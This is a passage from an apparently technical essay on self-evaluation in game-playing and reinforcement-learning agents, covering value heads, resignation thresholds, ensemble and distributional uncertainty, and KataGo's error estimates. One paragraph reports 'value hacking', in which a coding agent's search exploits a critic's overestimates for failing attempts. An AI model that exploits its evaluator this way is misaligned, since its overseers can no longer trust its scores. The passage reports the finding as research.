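The best reason to call this self-evaluation is that such values can lead a program away from positions it plays badly. Suppose a program can exchange pieces to reach either of two endings. It often fails to win the first, with bishop and knight, so that ending has a self-play value of 0.3. The second, with a rook, is easier, and the program wins it nearly every time, for a value of 0.95. Both endings have an optimal value of +1, so a program that acted on optimal values would have no reason to prefer either. A program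 using AlphaZero's method would favour the rook ending, just as the less skilled robot should favour the bridge.

Even the value of the opening position can depend on skill, although it hardly does in chess. Neumann and Gros point out that in most of the games they studied, including Connect Four, the first player wins under perfect play, but the opening position has a value of about zero when both players move at random. That value should rise as a program learns to exploit the first move.

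One argument against counting this value as self-evaluation is that it describes both players at once. A value of 0.3 for one player is −0.3 for the other, and the estimate assumes that they are equally good. Another is that the value head's output stays the same when AlphaZero searches less and plays worse.

Boige and colleagues add a further objection. Their training target uses the best available move, whether or not the program would play it, so their network learns to approximate the optimal value, which doesn't depend on who is playing. When this network replaced AlphaZero's value head, the search chose better moves. A program can therefore search well without estimating its own prospects, and an estimate purely about the game can work better.

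Two qualifications apply. Optimal values have an advantage against a perfect solver, though they also helped against MiniZero, which is not perfect. Boige and colleagues measured accuracy by comparison with perfect play, which can count a fair self-evaluation as an error, as with KataGo's low estimate in the Go puzzle.

The average value at the root after a search has a slightly better claim to be self-evaluation than the value head's output. If only one move wins and its prior is low, a short search may miss it, and both the root average and the program's chance of winning will then be lower than after a long search. But a search can also miss a danger, as KataGo's did in the ring attack, and the average is then too high when the program is about to lose.

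On balance, AlphaZero's value head rates positions, and its ratings depend partly on the skill AlphaZero had in training. The ratings can guide its choices sensibly while its abilities stay the same, but they would not reflect a loss of ability.

### Won games that go on too long

The search only compares moves with each other, so a program's values can correctly indicate that it is winning and still give little guidance about which move to play.

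Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, found that an AlphaZero agent that plays Hex sometimes delayed the end of a game it had already won. In Hex, players take turns filling cells on a board, and each tries to build a chain between two opposite edges. The agent was still strong, winning 92% of its games as Black on a 9 by 9 board against MoHex, an established Hex program.

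In one position, Black could win immediately by completing its chain. Lovering and colleagues ran the agent's search 100 times, and in most runs it gave a higher probability to a move that would win one turn later. In another position, taken from one of the agent's games against itself, Black had a guaranteed win and every move had an estimated value above 0.99. The researchers let the agent play on from there 100 times, and in 49 of them it took more moves than it needed to win.

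When all the averages are nearly equal, they cancel out of the selection formula's comparison, and the priors and visit counts determine which move it selects. The averages were nearly equal because the agent's reward was 1 for a win, however long it took. If each move by either player had discounted the reward by a factor of 0.99, an immediate win would have been worth 1 and a win one turn later 0.98. MoHex doesn't have this problem because it has a hand-written rule that completes the winning chain.

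Lovering and colleagues argue that the extra moves are not necessarily mistakes, since the agent can still win. A value above 0.99 was probably quite accurate as a forecast of the agent's success, but it couldn't distinguish between moves that all led to success.

The result is also a reason for caution when inferring an agent's abilities from its behaviour, because an agent that ignores a winning connection may still recognise it. Lovering and colleagues therefore tested the agent's knowledge of Hex patterns in positions where it would lose unless it used the pattern. By the end of training, it could use all the connecting patterns to win such games. It appeared to do worse in a version of the test where it could win without the pattern, because it often took a longer route to victory.

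### Searching with outdated values

Board games have fixed rules, so changes in the environment don't make AlphaZero's value estimates outdated. In *Improving Robustness of AlphaZero Algorithms to Test-Time Environment Changes*, Tamassia and Böhmer (2025) trained AlphaZero agents to cross a small maze with two walls, each with one opening, then changed the maze for testing. In the hardest tests, both openings had moved to the opposite side. The search used the new layout, but the network's weights still reflected the old one.

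Standard AlphaZero did very poorly in these tests, even with relatively many simulations. The network still gave high values to squares near the old openings, so the search kept returning to them. Walking into a wall leaves the agent in place and carries no penalty, so only the discount factor, 0.95 per step, lowers the value of such a path. If the network gives the square in front of a closed opening a value of 0.7 and the best open route is worth 0.5, a simulated path has to hit the wall seven times before its value falls below 0.5.

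Tamassia and Böhmer made three changes to the search. They set $c$ to zero, so the search always followed the highest average. They kept the useful part of the tree from one move to the next, and they removed any branch that returned to a square already on the same path. The agents then took close to the best route in every maze tested, even with few simulations. Without the third change, performance in the hardest tests fell almost to zero at every search length. Leaving out either of the other changes reduced performance less.

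Following wrong values more closely helps because a greedy search goes further along a path, which reveals sooner that the path leads nowhere. The network's values stay wrong throughout, but the averages in the tree improve as simulated steps add information about the new maze.

A search could help the impaired jumper in a similar way. If the robot simulated its jumps with an accurate model of its motor noise, half would end in a fall, and the average for jumping would drop from the frozen critic's 0.9 towards 0.5. The average would reflect the robot's current abilities, even though the critic does not. The model would have to include the damage, which someone or something would first have to detect. Tamassia and Böhmer tested only small mazes in which every action has a predictable result, so their results don't show how well the method copes with noise.

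### Critics that guide search outside games

A critic that developers would normally discard after training can also guide a search. In *Don't throw away your value model!*, Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2023) kept the critics of language models trained with PPO and used them in a tree search over possible next words. In one task, the model had to continue a negative passage in a positive tone. It succeeded 52% of the time when writing directly from its policy and 87% of the time with the search. For the reverse task, the rate rose from 65% to 91%. Replacing the critic with the reward model, which scores finished texts, gave worse results. The policy and critic had the same weights with and without the search, so a critic that fails the use condition in ordinary PPO can meet it once a search uses its output. The search runs 50 simulations per word fragment, which makes writing up to 100 times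 slower.

In *Guided Search Strategies in Non-Serializable Environments with Applications to Software Engineering Agents*, Zainullina, Golubev and colleagues (2025) used a critic to guide agents that fix software bugs. These agents can't easily return to an earlier state, which rules out a normal tree search, so the critic chose the most promising of four proposed actions at each step and then the best of several complete attempts. On 50 test problems, this raised the success rate of an agent based on the open model Qwen from 22.8% to 44.1% with ten attempts per problem, and that of an agent based on GPT-4o from 22% to 40% with five attempts. The critic's prompt included the name of the agent being judged, which should help it estimate that agent's prospects. But its training data included no attempts by GPT-4o, so much of what it learned about promising attempts must also apply to other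 agents. Choosing the highest-rated actions also raised the critic's average estimates for attempts that went on to fail. Zainullina and colleagues call this "value hacking" and suggest retraining the critic on the misleading attempts that the search finds.

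## Resigning on a predicted loss

When every move is bad, AlphaZero's search still picks the least bad one. With a resignation rule, the program also compares its values with a fixed threshold and resigns if they fall below it, so its forecast of defeat determines what it does.

### AlphaGo Zero's rule

Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, published in *Nature* in 2017, describe such a rule for AlphaGo Zero. The program resigns if two numbers are both below a threshold $v_{\text{resign}}$, namely the average value at the root of its search and the value of the best move it has found:

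$$V(\text{root}) < v_{\text{resign}} \quad\text{and}\quad \max_a Q(\text{root}, a) < v_{\text{resign}}$$

The second requirement matters when the search finds a good defence late. Suppose the threshold is −0.9 and the program runs 800 simulations. The first 760 follow moves worth −0.97, and the last 40 follow a defence worth −0.3. The root average is −0.94, which is below the threshold, but the defence is well above it, so the program keeps playing.

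Resigning can't improve a program's result, because a resigned game counts as a loss. AlphaGo Zero resigned clearly lost games during training to save computation. The training system automatically chose a resignation threshold that kept false positives, meaning games the program could have won if it had not resigned, below 5%. To measure false positives, it disabled resignation in 10% of the self-play games, or about 2,500 of the 25,000 in each round, and played them to the end.

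A resigned game always ends in the loss that the program predicted, so a record of resigned games makes the forecasts look perfect. Mistakes could be detected only in the games that continued after the program predicted a loss.

### How a false resignation corrupts training

When a program resigns a game it could have won, the system records a loss, and the value head learns from the wrong result for every position in the game.

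Suppose the value head badly underestimates a position from which the program would win 20% of the time, so that the correct value is −0.6. If the program resigns there in every game except the 10% that it has to play out, it will record a win in only 2% of games, and the value head will learn −0.96. Estimates for the positions that lead there will fall too, and the program may start to resign in those as well. The played-out games hardly correct the labels in this example, but they reveal the false resignations, and they help mainly because the system can then make the threshold stricter.

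### Experience with Minigo and ELF OpenGo

Developers who rebuilt these programs ran into this problem. *Minigo* describes an open reproduction of AlphaZero on Google's cloud computers. The project's log, *Results*, covers more than a dozen training runs.

At first the Minigo team played no games to the end, and later it played 5% to the end. When a run stalled in 2018, the team suspected that 5% was too few. They wrote that playing games to the end keeps the program from forgetting how to play endgames, and prevents a loop in which it resigns early, learns from those games, predicts losses more readily and resigns earlier still. They raised the share to 20%. But games played to the end were sometimes two or three times as long, and most of the extra positions came after the result was clear, so the network learned little from them. The team then settled on 10%. The best networks from the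 next run beat the previous ones convincingly, although the team had also changed the learning rate and other settings.

One team member tested how much harm wrong game results do by flipping a random share of the results in the training data. Flipping 5% dramatically affected the value head's error. AlphaGo Zero's limit allowed false resignations at about the same rate, but the comparison is rough because random flips pull all estimates towards zero, while false resignations make the estimates for losing players too low.

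In another run, the team changed the starting value that the search gives to unexplored moves, and the rate of false resignations swung wildly. The team couldn't measure the rate soon enough to control it, because whenever a new network came into use, the games that ended in resignation finished before the longer played-out games. The network's early resignations therefore entered the training data before anyone knew how many were wrong. The team stopped the run after three days. They later replaced the manual process of reading a graph and editing the threshold, which cut the delay from hours to minutes.

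*ELF OpenGo* (Tian, Ma and colleagues, 2019) reports a similar problem in Facebook's reproduction of AlphaZero, which also had a target false-positive rate of 5%. Early in training, the network overestimated White's chances, so Black resigned too soon and the stored games became less varied. While its estimates were getting worse, the value head's error fell, probably because "White wins" had become an easy prediction. Training on equal numbers of games won by Black and by White corrected the problem, and the error rose back to a steady level.

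### A chess program with a confidence bound

A measured rate of false resignations can also be low by chance. If 5 of 100 resignations turn out to be false, the true rate could easily be 10%. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (Braun, September 2026) describes an AlphaZero-style program that takes this into account. Braun trained it from random play in two and a half days, on eight graphics processors that cost $43.20 to rent.

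Braun's system selects 20% of games at the start and never allows resignation in them. In these games, it records when a player would have resigned under each threshold in a range from −0.99 to −0.70. As in AlphaGo Zero, both the root value and the value of the best explored move must cross the threshold. The resignation counts as false if that player goes on to win or draw. The system accepts a threshold only if it has at least 100 such hypothetical resignations and the upper end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval for the false-resignation rate is no higher than 2.5%. It can switch to a stricter threshold immediately, but can relax it by at most 0.01 each time it releases an updated network for self-play.

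With an exact binomial calculation, the upper bound $p_u$ after $n$ resignations with no errors is the rate at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

$$(1 - p_u)^n = 0.05$$

To bring $p_u$ down to 0.025, the system needs $n \geq \ln 0.05 / \ln 0.975 \approx 118.3$, or 119 error-free resignations. It needs 188 resignations if one is an error and 250 if two are. After 100 error-free resignations, the bound is still 0.0295, so the separate minimum of 100 would have no effect. Braun doesn't name the formula. The Wilson interval, a common approximation, would require 106. The simplest normal approximation gives an upper bound of zero after any error-free record, however short, so the minimum of 100 would be an important safeguard if the system used it.

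Collecting this many observations should not take long. The run produced 3.25 million games over 817 blocks of training, or about 4,000 per block. About 800 of the games in each block could not end in resignation.

The 95% confidence is probably somewhat overstated, because it applies to one threshold tested once, whereas the system repeatedly tests many thresholds while the network changes. If it picks the most permissive threshold that passes, it will tend to pick one that had a lucky record. Braun's plots show periods when the error estimates exceeded the 2.5% target. The system also ignores games that reach the length limit, because they have no natural result. In some of these games the stronger side failed to win, so leaving them out could make resignation look safer than it is.

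The method works even if the values aren't calibrated. They only need to separate lost games from the rest, because the played-out games determine where to put the threshold. Braun's search shrinks values by 1% for each move by either player, so a forced loss 30 such moves ahead counts as −0.74 instead of −1. In Minigo, a change in how the search treated unexplored moves shifted the appropriate threshold from between −0.8 and −0.95 to between −0.5 and −0.7. A calibrated value of −0.6 would mean a 20% chance of winning, but the played-out games indicated that −0.6 was low enough to resign.

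### Does it matter who wrote the rule?

Resignation clearly meets the use condition. If an experimenter set both values to −0.95 in a winning position, a program with a threshold of −0.9 would resign. But a programmer wrote the line of code that connects the low value to the resignation. The program didn't learn it, so the judgement might seem to be the programmer's.

If the programmer had reversed the inequality in the resignation rule by mistake, the program would resign games it was winning, and nothing it learned about choosing moves would stop it. A policy that could choose to resign, and learned from reward when to do so, would correct such a mistake. It could also learn to consider other things, such as the opponent's strength.

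Such a policy would need a reason to resign, however. Let $p$ be its chance of winning and $c$ the cost of playing on, for example in computing time. With 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, playing on is worth $2p - 1 - c$ and resigning is worth −1. Resigning is better when

$$2p - 1 - c < -1, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p < \frac{c}{2}$$

If there is no penalty for playing on, resigning never improves the expected result. If the penalty is 0.1, the policy should resign when its chance of winning is below 5%, which corresponds to a value of −0.9. So a designer who wants the program to resign at that point has to choose either the threshold or the penalty.

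A learned link also makes it harder to tell whether an estimate is involved. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024) describes Allie, a model that learned chess from human games and treats resignation as another move to predict. Allie has a value head, but a separate head gives the probability of resigning, so deleting the value head would leave that probability unchanged. Like the dolphin that may have learned which tones to skip, Allie could have learned which positions people resign in without estimating anyone's chance of winning. *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess* (2026) describes a model with a dedicated head that predicts whether a human will resign. Both models learned when people resign, which is different from learning when the model itself will lose.

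The use condition doesn't depend on who made the link between the estimate and the action. If a resignation rule failed the condition because people wrote it, AlphaZero's search would fail too, since people also wrote the formula that turns its values into moves. The link's origin matters more for predicting what else the program will do. A hand-written rule connects the estimate to one act, so a program that resigns at −0.9 may not respond to −0.85 in any other way, such as by thinking longer. A policy that learned by itself to resign when its estimate was low would more plausibly use the estimate in other decisions too.

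### The same position with a weaker player

A program that resigns might be estimating its own chances of winning or only evaluating the position. Researchers can distinguish the two by putting a weaker player in the same position.

Suppose a program that resigns below −0.9 faces a position that its value head rates at −0.85. Against an equal opponent, it would win about 7.5% of the time. If it has to play a random move every tenth turn while its opponent plays as well as before, it will almost never win, and it should resign. But the value head receives the same board and still outputs −0.85, so the program plays on. If the opponent also has this handicap, comebacks become more common and the program should wait longer before resigning, but the value head still outputs −0.85.

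An experiment with shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, shows how large this effect can be. In *Can AI Resign at the Right Time in a Game of Shogi?*, Pan, Zhou and colleagues (2024) weakened a strong engine by making it choose second-best or worse moves more often. The engine played 300 games against itself at each of four skill settings. The researchers based the resignation threshold on the largest advantage an eventual loser had held, since a player further behind than that has little hope of recovering.

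| Skill setting | Deficit at which to resign (engine's points) | Average moves without the rule | Average moves with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 (strongest) | 850 | 166 | 110 |
| 15 | 2,950 | 141 | 112 |
| 10 | 6,450 | 134 | 116 |
| 5 (weakest) | 9,999 | 121 | 121 |

A player who was 1,000 points behind should therefore have resigned at the strongest setting and played on at the other three. At the weakest setting, the rule didn't shorten games at all. These thresholds are imprecise because they depend on the most extreme games in each set, but a nearly twelvefold difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The skill setting changes which moves the engine plays but apparently not how it scores a position, so the researchers had to account for skill by changing the threshold.

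AlphaGo Zero and Braun's program make this adjustment automatically during training. If the program gets worse at converting winning positions into wins, more of its opponents' hypothetical resignations turn out to be false, and the threshold becomes stricter. The value and threshold together thus depend on the program's skill, and come closer to meeting the own-prospects condition than the value alone. But they reflect only its skill against itself, and only while the system keeps playing out games. Once training ends and the threshold is fixed, it no longer adjusts if the program gets weaker. The program can also fail to resign when it should. In the games KataGo lost to the ring attack, its predicted chance of winning stayed so high that it would usually have had no reason to resign until just before the capture.

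Allie's probability of resigning can depend on the players' skill as well as on the board, because each game record it processes begins with their skill levels. But Allie receives the skill level as a label for the humans it imitates and does not infer it from its own results. If someone damaged the model and left the label unchanged, Allie would have no signal to resign sooner.

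## Uncertainty estimates that drive exploration or caution

A value of −0.9 can mean that a program has lost nearly every similar game, or that its network has never processed a similar position and is extrapolating. Resigning makes more sense in the familiar position than in the strange one, but the value is the same in both. Some agents therefore have further outputs that estimate how uncertain a value is. Three different quantities go by that name:

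- *Disagreement in an ensemble* is meant to measure epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of experience and shrinks with more data.
- *The spread of a predicted return distribution* mostly measures aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from chance in the environment or the policy. More data makes the predicted spread more accurate, but not necessarily smaller.
- *A predicted error* can reflect both, since inexperience and chance can each make an estimate miss.

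### Boldness and caution from the same estimate

Suppose an agent has five value heads. They rate a risky action at 0.9, 0.5, 0.1, 0.6 and 0.4, and they all rate a safe action at 0.45. The risky action has a mean $\mu$ of 0.5 and a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 0.26. A designer can combine the two in one score:

$$\text{score}(a) = \mu(a) + \beta\,\sigma(a)$$

With $\beta = 1$, the risky action scores 0.76 and the agent takes it. With $\beta = -1$, it scores 0.24 and the agent takes the safe action. The choice switches when $\beta$ is about −0.19.

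The heads' outputs are the same whichever sign $\beta$ has, so the designer makes the agent bold or cautious by choosing the sign. A positive $\beta$ makes sense in a simulator, where a failure does little harm and trying the action would show whether 0.9 or 0.1 was closer to the truth. A negative $\beta$ makes sense where a failure would break the robot. This complicates the use condition, which requires an estimate to affect choices in the appropriate direction. That direction is usually obvious for a success estimate, but for an uncertainty estimate it depends on how much harm mistakes do and whether the agent can still learn from them.

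### One head per episode

An agent can also explore with an ensemble without calculating a standard deviation. A standard deep Q-network (DQN) estimates the value of every action and normally takes the highest-rated one, with an occasional random action for exploration. In *Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN*, Osband, Blundell and colleagues (2016) modified this design to have ten value heads on a shared trunk. Their agent picks one head at random at the start of each episode and takes that head's highest-rated actions until the episode ends. Three of the five heads in the example above rate the risky action higher than the safe one, so an agent using this method would take the risky action in about 60% of episodes.

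Following one head for a whole episode matters when a reward is many steps away. Osband and colleagues tested this on a chain of positions with a small reward near the start and a larger one at the far end. An agent that explores by taking random steps nearly always turns back before reaching the larger reward. On a chain of 30 positions, it would need more than 500,000 episodes on average to learn the best policy. In runs of 2,000 episodes, bootstrapped DQN was the only method tested whose learning time grew gradually with the length of the chain. Two other agents with the same network failed on long chains. One picked a new head at every step, and the other followed the heads' majority vote. Having the ensemble is therefore not enough, because the agent also has to act on it consistently.

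On 49 Atari games, bootstrapped DQN reached human-level scores about 30% faster than DQN on average, but the two had roughly similar best scores. In these evaluations, bootstrapped DQN chose actions by a majority vote of its heads, so the random choice of head affected only how it gathered experience.

### Carrying uncertainty through a search

AlphaZero's search averages values from the positions it reaches, without regard to how familiar they are. Oren, Spaan and colleagues (2022), in *Epistemic Monte Carlo Tree Search*, added a second quantity that passes back up the tree along with the value. If $\nu$ is the return that one simulation predicts, its variance is

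$$\mathrm{Var}[\nu(s,a)] = \mathrm{Var}[\hat R(s,a)] + \gamma^2\,\mathrm{Var}[\nu(s',a')]$$

Here $\hat R$ is the predicted reward, and $s'$ and $a'$ are the next state and action. The search then adds $\beta$ times the average standard deviation to each move's average value, so it can favour a move because that move leads to an unfamiliar state several moves later.

One test was to write programs in Subleq, a language with a single instruction. The agent chose one of 16 memory addresses at a time and received a reward only for a correct program. The harder task was to output the input unchanged. Its known solution has six addresses, so a blind search would cover about 16 million combinations. The uncertainty-seeking agents found a correct program with far less experience than AlphaZero. As a measure of familiarity, counting how often the agent had seen each complete state worked less well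 than counting only the program's inputs and outputs. The latter directed the agent towards addresses that changed the result.

Oren and colleagues suggest a negative $\beta$ for caution, but their experiments cover only exploration. The researchers used the uncertainty estimate to guide the agents' moves during training and left it out when evaluating the trained agents.

Exploring unfamiliar positions helps less when nearly everything is unfamiliar. Vadocz (2024), in *Exploration When Everything Looks New*, applied the method to the board game Tak. The agents reached a larger share of new positions but played no better. With exact counts, almost every position was new after a few moves, so uncertainty gave the agents no reason to prefer one direction to another. Vadocz also tried an estimator that trains one network to copy another with fixed random weights, since the copy should be less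 accurate on unfamiliar inputs. The copy's error fell about as fast on positions it had not trained on as on those it had, so the estimator failed the accuracy condition. Vadocz trained each kind of agent only one to three times, which is enough to rule out a dramatic benefit but not a small one.

*Uncertainty-Guided Exploration for Efficient AlphaZero Training* (Cheng, Tsai and colleagues, 2025) describes a self-play method that returns to positions of highly uncertain value in a finished game and plays out alternatives from there, using moves that the search had ranked second. Ten variations per game worked best. Sample efficiency, meaning how much the program learns from a given amount of data, improved by 58.5% early in training on a 9 by 9 Go board and by 47.3% late in training on the full board. The method also averages game results across the variations, which makes the value head's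 training targets less noisy, so some of the gain may come from this averaging rather than from choosing uncertain positions.

### Return distributions and the worst outcomes

Ordinary value heads can agree that an action is worth 7 whether it always earns 7 or usually earns 10 and occasionally ends in disaster, but a return distribution distinguishes the two cases.

A *categorical* head predicts a distribution of returns by giving a probability to each of a fixed set of returns. A *quantile* head predicts the returns that given shares of outcomes will fall below. To learn the 10% quantile, for example, training penalises an overestimate nine times as heavily as an equal underestimate, which moves the prediction towards the return that one outcome in ten falls below.

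With $N$ predicted quantiles $z_1, \dots, z_N$ in ascending order, the agent can judge an action by the mean of its worst outcomes, known as the *conditional value at risk* (CVaR):

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\eta(s,a) = \frac{1}{\eta N}\sum_{i=1}^{\eta N} z_i(s,a)$$

The designer sets $\eta$, the share of worst outcomes to consider. Suppose a fast route earns 10 nine times in ten and −20 otherwise, while a slow route always earns 6. The fast route has the higher mean, 7. But with ten quantiles and $\eta = 0.2$, its score is the average of its two lowest quantiles, −20 and 10, which is −5, so the agent takes the slow route.

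The system in Kanazawa, Wang and Gupta's *Distributional Actor-Critic Ensemble for Uncertainty-Aware Continuous Control* (2022) uses disagreement between its critics for exploration and the predicted distribution of returns for caution. During training, it sometimes takes actions that increase the disagreement. Its actors learn to maximise an average of the critics' predicted quantiles, which can be limited to the worst ones. On a simulated one-legged robot, training on the worst third of outcomes gave an average return of 1,742, compared with 1,675 for training on all of them. With 20 runs of each, the difference is about one standard error and could easily be chance. Both did much better than the standard algorithm, which averaged 1,111.

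On a simulated power grid, where returns are negative and closer to zero is better, a version that sought disagreement but was neutral about risk at first learned faster than the standard algorithm. After 4,800 steps it averaged −48, while the standard algorithm averaged −123. By 15,000 steps the standard algorithm had overtaken it, with −27 against −46.

Once training ends, the system stops seeking disagreement. If it has several actors, it still uses the critics to pick the proposal with the best predicted quantiles, so the return distribution affects choices at run time. A system with only one actor doesn't use the critics' outputs when it acts, and any caution is stored in the policy's weights. Kanazawa and colleagues suggest showing both kinds of uncertainty to human operators.

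### When only the mean chooses

Many agents learn a return distribution and then ignore its shape. They take the action with the highest mean:

$$a = \arg\max_{a}\ \sum_i p_i(s,a)\,z_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the predicted probability of return $z_i$. If an experimenter widened the distribution without moving its mean, the agent would act the same way, so the spread, unlike the mean, fails the use condition.

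Such agents have still often scored better than agents that learn only the mean. To find out why, Lyle, Castro and Bellemare (2019), in *A Comparative Analysis of Expected and Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, compared the two kinds of agent on identical experience. They proved that if the agent stores a separate prediction for every state and action, the usual distributional updates produce the same means as ordinary updates, and so the same choices. The same holds for some methods that compute predictions as a weighted sum of fixed features. In these cases, learning the distribution can't help the agent identify better actions or make its estimates less noisy.

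The two approaches behave differently in deep networks, which also learn the features. When balancing a pole on a cart, a categorical method called C51 generally learned faster than DQN, though both reached the same final performance. Another distributional method did worse, especially on a harder task. With fixed features, the distributional methods had no advantage and needed more features to work at all. Lyle and colleagues conclude that the benefit comes mainly from better learning in the network's earlier layers, along with the way C51 computes its probabilities.

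*An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023) gives a plausible reason why training on distributions helps. A network trained only on means learns to distinguish only states with different means, but training on distributions also teaches it to distinguish a certain draw from an even chance of winning or losing. This gives the trunk more informative features, which can improve the estimates for other states. Like KataGo's prediction of the opponent's reply, the predicted spread improves the agent although the agent doesn't use it to choose actions.

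An earlier experiment shows the opposite arrangement. Nikolov, Kirschner and colleagues (2018), in *Information-Directed Exploration for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, added a distributional head to an ensemble but blocked its gradient from the trunk, so it could not improve the features. Its predicted variance $\rho^2$ instead helped to choose actions during training:

$$a = \arg\min_{a}\ \frac{\hat\Delta(s,a)^2}{\log\!\big(1 + \sigma(s,a)^2/\rho(s,a)^2\big)}$$

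The numerator is a cautious estimate of how much return the agent gives up by taking the action. The denominator estimates how much the agent would learn from it, which increases when the heads disagree more and decreases when the outcomes are noisier. For the risky action above, $\sigma^2$ is 0.068, so reducing $\rho^2$ from 1 to 0.25 makes trying it nearly four times as informative by this measure.

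Across 55 Atari games, the agent's average score was 1,058% of the human level, compared with 757% when $\rho^2$ was a constant. The trained agent took the action with the highest average across the ensemble, so the distributional head could affect this result only by changing the experience the agent collected.

### Separating ignorance from chance

Estimating both kinds of uncertainty requires an ensemble whose members each predict a distribution. Suppose two heads each predict two quantiles. If both predict 0 and 1, their predictions match, and each gives 0 and 1 as equally likely outcomes. If one predicts 0 and 0 while the other predicts 1 and 1, neither prediction has any spread, but the two predictions differ. The four numbers have the same variance when pooled in both cases.

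Carrasco-Davis, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay*, use a calculation that separates them. If $z_{i,k}$ is quantile $i$ from head $k$, then

$$\text{epistemic} = \mathbb{E}_i\big[\mathrm{Var}_k(z_{i,k})\big], \qquad \text{aleatoric} = \mathrm{Var}_i\big(\mathbb{E}_k[z_{i,k}]\big)$$

For the agreed coin toss, the epistemic part is 0 and the aleatoric part is 0.25. For the two conflicting certainties, it is the other way round.

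The new method uses these estimates to decide which memories an agent should train on. Many agents store past experience and replay it, often prioritising steps with large prediction errors. But a step with a random reward keeps producing large errors however much the agent trains on it. The new method instead prioritises steps with high epistemic and low aleatoric uncertainty. On 57 Atari games, with three runs per game, it had a higher median score than an otherwise identical ensemble that prioritised by prediction error. The estimates affect the agent's later behaviour by changing what it trains on, but the agent does not use them to choose actions.

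### How a shared trunk produces false agreement

Disagreement indicates a lack of experience only if the heads diverge on unfamiliar inputs, and a shared trunk can prevent this. Each head $k$ computes its estimate from the trunk's features $h(s)$:

$$Q_k(s,a) = f_k\big(h(s),a\big)$$

If two states have the same features, each head gives the same output for both. Suppose the jumping robot trained only on dry ground, and its trunk learned to extract the width of the gap and discard the colour of the surface. At an icy edge, the features match those of a familiar dry gap, so all the heads output about 0.9. Any heads added to the same trunk would receive the same features, so they could not detect the ice either.

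Osband and colleagues acknowledge that a shared trunk makes the heads less diverse. In their Atari experiments, they also trained every head on all the data. The heads still learned distinct policies, perhaps because they had different starting weights and separate training targets. But on a small, noisy prediction task, the estimates were meaningful only when each head had different data.

Separate networks that learn in similar ways can also agree on a wrong estimate. Carrasco-Davis and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which all members start out identical, so their disagreement is zero however wrong they are. To expose errors that the members share, the researchers add the squared distance between the ensemble's average and the training target. This works for choosing memories to replay, because the reward and the next state are already recorded. An agent deciding whether to jump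 a gap can't use this measure, because the result isn't available until after the jump.

A larger ensemble isn't always better. In a task of finding a small target inside a cube, Kanazawa and colleagues got an average return of −8.8 with three critics and −15.1 with ten, and they could not explain the difference.

### KataGo's predicted error

The methods document of KataGo gives the details of its predicted-error head. KataGo has a value head for the near future, $v_{\text{short}}$, which predicts an average of the search's evaluations over roughly the next six turns. The error head learns to predict the squared gap between that prediction and what the searches found:

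$$\Big(v_{\text{short}}(s_t) - (1-\lambda)\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\lambda^k\,V_{\text{search}}(s_{t+k})\Big)^2, \qquad \lambda \approx \tfrac{5}{6}$$

Training blocks this loss from changing the value estimate, which might otherwise shift to make its errors easier to predict. According to the project, the predicted error is low in calm positions, rises sharply when a fight breaks out and falls once it is resolved.

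KataGo's search gives less weight to evaluations with a high predicted error. Suppose one continuation has a value of 0.8 and a predicted error of 0.4, and another has a value of 0.2 and a predicted error of 0.1. Their plain average is 0.5, but weighting them in inverse proportion to their predicted errors gives 0.32. This method and another change, which makes the search explore more widely where its evaluations vary more, together made KataGo about 50 Elo points stronger than a well-tuned version of the previous release. The project gives no separate figure for the error weighting.

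KataGo also uses the predicted error to make its search bolder. An additional policy head trains mainly on positions where the next few turns went much better than expected, relative to the predicted error. It therefore suggests moves that might turn out surprisingly well, and using it in the search adds roughly 40 to 90 Elo points. Bold suggestions do little harm here because the search can usually discard a bad one before KataGo plays it.

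The error head can miss mistakes that persist across KataGo's searches, because its training target comes from those searches. In the games KataGo lost to the ring attack, its evaluation usually barely changed until just before the capture, so for most of the game the gap between one evaluation and those a few turns later was close to zero. Even a perfectly trained error head would have predicted a small error while KataGo was losing.

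### Uncertainty about the world and about oneself

Ensemble disagreement is in one sense about the agent, or at least about its past experience, even when the estimates concern gaps, routes or Go positions. Oren and colleagues point out that a learned value can be epistemically uncertain even if the agent has a perfect model of its environment, because the uncertainty depends on the data that trained the value function. AlphaZero, for example, has the exact rules of its games, so it has no uncertainty about how the board works. If two copies of a program were trained on different games, the members of each copy's ensemble could disagree about different positions.

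That does not make it an estimate of the agent's prospects. If the robot has fallen into a very wide gap a thousand times, all its heads should output a value close to zero, so its uncertainty and its chance of success are both low. Both might be high for a gap covered in an unfamiliar but harmless pattern. The cautious score $\mu - \sigma$ comes closer to the own-prospects condition, because it combines an estimate of the agent's return with an allowance for inexperience. But for the jumper with noisy leg motors, a frozen ensemble would still output 0.9, with its heads agreeing as closely as before.

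The spread of a return distribution also depends partly on the agent. A clumsy robot's results vary more than a skilled robot's when both jump the same gap, so a distributional critic trained on the clumsy robot's jumps would learn a wider spread. The critic would have the same difficulty as an ordinary one if the robot's abilities changed after training.

KataGo's error head is most clearly about the agent, since a better network would have smaller errors in the same position. But the head estimates how accurate an evaluation is, and a program can accurately evaluate a game it is certain to lose. The head's weights are also fixed after training.

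Another method in the KataGo document measures errors during the game. Whenever the program searches deeper into a position, it compares the network's original evaluation with the result. It groups these errors by the last two moves and the stones around the latest one, and subtracts 35% of the group's average error from the network's evaluations of similar positions. If the network rates a tactic 0.4 too high, the program lowers its rating by 0.14 the next time the tactic appears elsewhere in the search. The method adds about 30 to 60 Elo points. If someone damaged the network so that it overrated that tactic, the correction would grow within a single search, without retraining, as long as searching deeper revealed the mistake.

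## Deciding when to stop computing

A network can also control how long it computes. Most networks pass every input through the same number of layers, so an easy puzzle takes as much computation as a hard one. A *recurrent* network can apply the same layers repeatedly, and each pass can improve its answer. A halting head determines when to stop. Its output affects what the network does, but doesn't necessarily estimate the network's success.

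### Adaptive Computation Time

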